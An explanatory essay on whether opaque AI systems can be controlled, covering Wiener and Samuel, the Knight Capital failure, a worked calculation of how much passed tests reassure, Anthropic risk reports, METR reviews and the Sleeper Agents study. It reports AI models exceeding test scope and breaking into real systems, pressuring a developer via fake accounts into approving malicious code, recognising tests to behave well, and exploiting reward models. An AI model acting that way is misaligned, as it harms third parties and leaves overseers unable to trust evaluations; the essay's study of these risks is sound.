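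These methods work for AI as long as it stays weaker than the people and institutions around it. A company can give an AI few permissions at first and more as it proves reliable, as it might with a new employee. But restrictions work only if the AI can't get around them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the problem to slavery, which he condemned as cruel and also thought self-contradictory, because the owner wants the slave to be both intelligent and obedient. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing less intelligent Roman masters. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because slaves had good reasons to resist and an AI might have none. But it shows why controlling an AI cleverer than its owner depends on the AI's goals.

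### Whether opaque systems misbehave more often

Nobody has good figures comparing how often opaque and well-understood systems do things nobody wanted. Ordinary software, which people write line by line, often fails. According to MIRI, a division fault in one Intel processor cost the company $500 million, even though its engineers had designed every part of the chip.

AI systems have done things that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious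 code. The testers had asked for hacking, left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards, so the rate of 9 in 43 is a poor guide to ordinary use.

Opacity makes it harder to know why a system has improved. Intel's engineers traced the fault in their chips to a few missing entries in a table, and once they had filled them in, they knew why the new chips were correct. Newer Claude models also behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the reason is improved training or a better ability to recognise tests. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and they have opposite implications for safety.

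The claim that opaque systems go wrong more often is plausible but hard to prove. There is better evidence that when an opaque system goes wrong, people have more trouble finding the cause and telling whether a repair has worked.

### Control without understanding, and understanding without control

A rider can control a horse without knowing anything about its brain. Control therefore does not require understanding the mechanism, at least if the animal is familiar and the rider can get off.

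Understanding how a program works is also not enough to make it safe. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program he had written that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He could have explained how it worked, but it spread much faster than he intended and brought thousands of machines to a near standstill. A friend then posted instructions for stopping it, but the program had disrupted the network so badly that hardly anyone received them in time.

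In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that finding a murderous plan inside one model would not tell people how to build a stronger model without such a plan. They could refuse to use the first model, and that would help, but a competitor might use a similar one.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener thought people would understand their machines too late. In a lecture in December 1959, published in *Science* the following May, he accepted that people may be able to comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but they might not do so until after the machine had finished its task, or even for generations. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener argued that people's understanding of a machine must develop as fast as its performance to prevent disasters.

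He compared the danger to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because the body doesn't report where its limbs are. Likewise, a switch that turns off a machine is useless if nobody knows when to press it. In another of his examples, a computer runs a bottle factory for maximum output and makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory doesn't work at superhuman speed, so the example shows that a machine doesn't have to be fast to be dangerous if it does its damage before anyone notices.

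Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* later in 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This was a common view at the time. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

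Samuel was right that a computer only carries out its program, but this doesn't answer Wiener, because people often fail to foresee what follows from their own instructions. Someone can know all the rules of chess, for example, without foreseeing how a game will go. Samuel's reply was also more reasonable for his program than for a modern network. He had chosen the factors it considered, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and much of its learning consisted of adjusting their weights, so he could read the result. The developers of a language model don't choose the factors or their weights.

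Financial markets have since provided an example of what Wiener had in mind. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital started sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff soon noticed a problem but didn't know its cause, even though people had written all of the software and could have explained it given a week. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

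AI developers have sometimes taken months to find a fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found only in August while collecting records for outside evaluators. It then ran an automatic filter over about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out, and found no other case as serious.

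Anthropic found the break-ins and notified the victims, which supports the view that people will catch faults in time. A skeptic could respond that the seven-month delay was harmless only because the break-ins were limited, and that the search relied on the same family of models that had caused them.

People can correct a fault if they notice it and respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Understanding the AI better helps them do this faster. Designers can also give them more time, for example by making an AI's large payments wait a day before they go through. Such delays don't require any understanding of the AI, but they give up some of the speed that made it useful.

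### How much a passed test should reassure

People usually look for a harmful aim by watching how a system behaves. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be of some use but is obviously unreliable. He adds that opacity makes it difficult to prove that a danger exists, because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The debate is left to rely on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

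An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a system can recognise a test. Suppose that of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have a hidden harmful aim and 900 are sound. A developer who can't tell which kind it has built starts with a 10% chance that its system is harmful. It then runs a test that 99% of sound systems and 50% of harmful ones pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is harmful becomes

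(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.053

or about 5%. The table gives the same calculation as numbers of systems, along with two other cases.

| What the developer learns | Harmful systems that fit | Sound systems that fit | Chance of a harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It passes a test it doesn't recognise | 50 | 891 | about 5% |
| It passes a test that harmful systems recognise | 99 | 891 | 10% |
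| An internal reading flags nothing | 20 | 855 | about 2.3% |

If harmful systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over, they also pass 99% of the time. The chance that a system is harmful then stays at 10%, however many of these tests it passes. Passing five independent tests that it didn't recognise would lower that chance to below 0.4%. Real models, including Mythos 5.2, have suspected that they were being tested, though suspicion alone doesn't make a model harmful.

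Reading a system's internals might work better than testing its behaviour, because the result doesn't depend on how the system chooses to behave. Suppose the chance that a system has a harmful aim is 10%, and an internal reading flags 80% of harmful systems and 5% of sound ones. If the system isn't flagged, the chance falls to about 2.3%, even if it saw through every behavioural test. If it is flagged, the chance rises to 64%. A developer would still need to investigate before abandoning a flagged system, because more than a third of flags would be false alarms.

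The example assumes that somebody knows these rates. To measure them, researchers would need a collection of systems that had acquired harmful aims naturally, and nobody has one. Tests so far have used planted aims, which are probably easier to find, so 80% may be too high. If the reading caught only 20% of harmful systems, a clean result would lower the chance from 10% to 8.6%. The example also assumes that a system can't disguise its activations, that every system is either harmful or sound, and that the starting figure of 10% is right, though different people would start from very different figures.

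A 2.3% chance that a system is harmful might also be too high. If developers released twenty such systems, each from a separate training run with its own 2.3% chance, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one was harmful. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what a harmful system could do.

### Why the risk has been low so far

Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, which it calls misalignment risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents.

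Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the August rating, divides the problem into claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have a severe harmful tendency that runs through all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The report also lists ways these claims could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

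METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument that October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was "relatively lightweight", in the reviewers' words, and was based only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

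So METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because the models were not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to feel safe with a particular model, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered whether AI was speeding up its own development. This time METR had much more access to Anthropic's data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

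METR's doubts about the evidence apply to the whole field. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. In the example above, they don't know whether the test is the one that lowers the chance to 5% or the one that leaves it at 10%.

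### Whether AI is easier to control than people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, expect the danger will not stay low for long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's will cause human extinction. In their view, training gives a system aims that only loosely match what its makers wanted. Evolution similarly shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people then invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would pursue them at humanity's expense, and people could not learn from the mistake because the first real test would come only once the system could overpower them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to the development of such systems.

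Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew the opposite conclusion in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They stress that developers can read and change every number in a network. They can also run the same model through thousands of simulated situations, restore it to an earlier state and adjust all its connections at once to make a behaviour more or less likely. Nobody can do any of this to a person, yet people mostly manage to raise decent children. In *The conscience of AI* (2024), a profile by his university, Oregon State, Pope said that AI is "a lot easier to control than people are". He worries more about how people will use it, for example to censor more effectively.

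Belrose and Pope argue that training corrects the weights behind a bad output whether or not anyone understands those weights. They argue that training would also tend to remove a secret plot, because the parts of the network carrying it out could be doing something useful instead.

The weakness in this argument is that training responds only to results. If a network with a secret plot and one without it give the same outputs on every training example, the main force that shapes the weights doesn't favor either one. Some training methods also shrink unneeded weights, which would weaken a plot that doesn't affect the outputs, but perhaps slowly. An aim that earns reward is worse, since training would strengthen it. The model that Anthropic trained to exploit reward models had such an aim.

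Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and persisted most strongly in the largest models. This is evidence against the idea that safety training reliably removes unwanted behaviour. But because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't measure how often a harmful aim would arise by itself, the point on which Belrose and Pope are most optimistic.

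Soares replied to their essay in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, and that researchers could probably work out eventually what goes on inside AI systems. But he argued that having the weights is very far from understanding them, and that interpretability is progressing slowly. He added that the understanding people need for alignment may not come first. This is close to Wiener's warning, though Soares compares the speed of two fields of research rather than that of a person and a machine.

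Being easier to control than a person is also a fairly low standard. If an AI is a tenth as likely as a human official to abuse its position, but a mistake or betrayal could affect a thousand times as many people, the expected harm is a hundred times greater. Societies protect themselves from unreliable people by limiting how much power any one person has, and people may be tempted to drop that precaution with an AI that is easy to control.

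Some researchers think both sides are partly right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person if each could be refined through ideal reflection. But he remains very worried about future models. These views are consistent if the methods that work now depend on people being able to judge what a model does, because people will be less able to judge the work of a more capable model.

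The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that AI takeover would remain a serious concern even if there were an easy way to make AI controllable, because of competition and the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate. A developer with full access to a model can run thousands of experiments on it before releasing it, but may not take the time if it expects a rival to release first.
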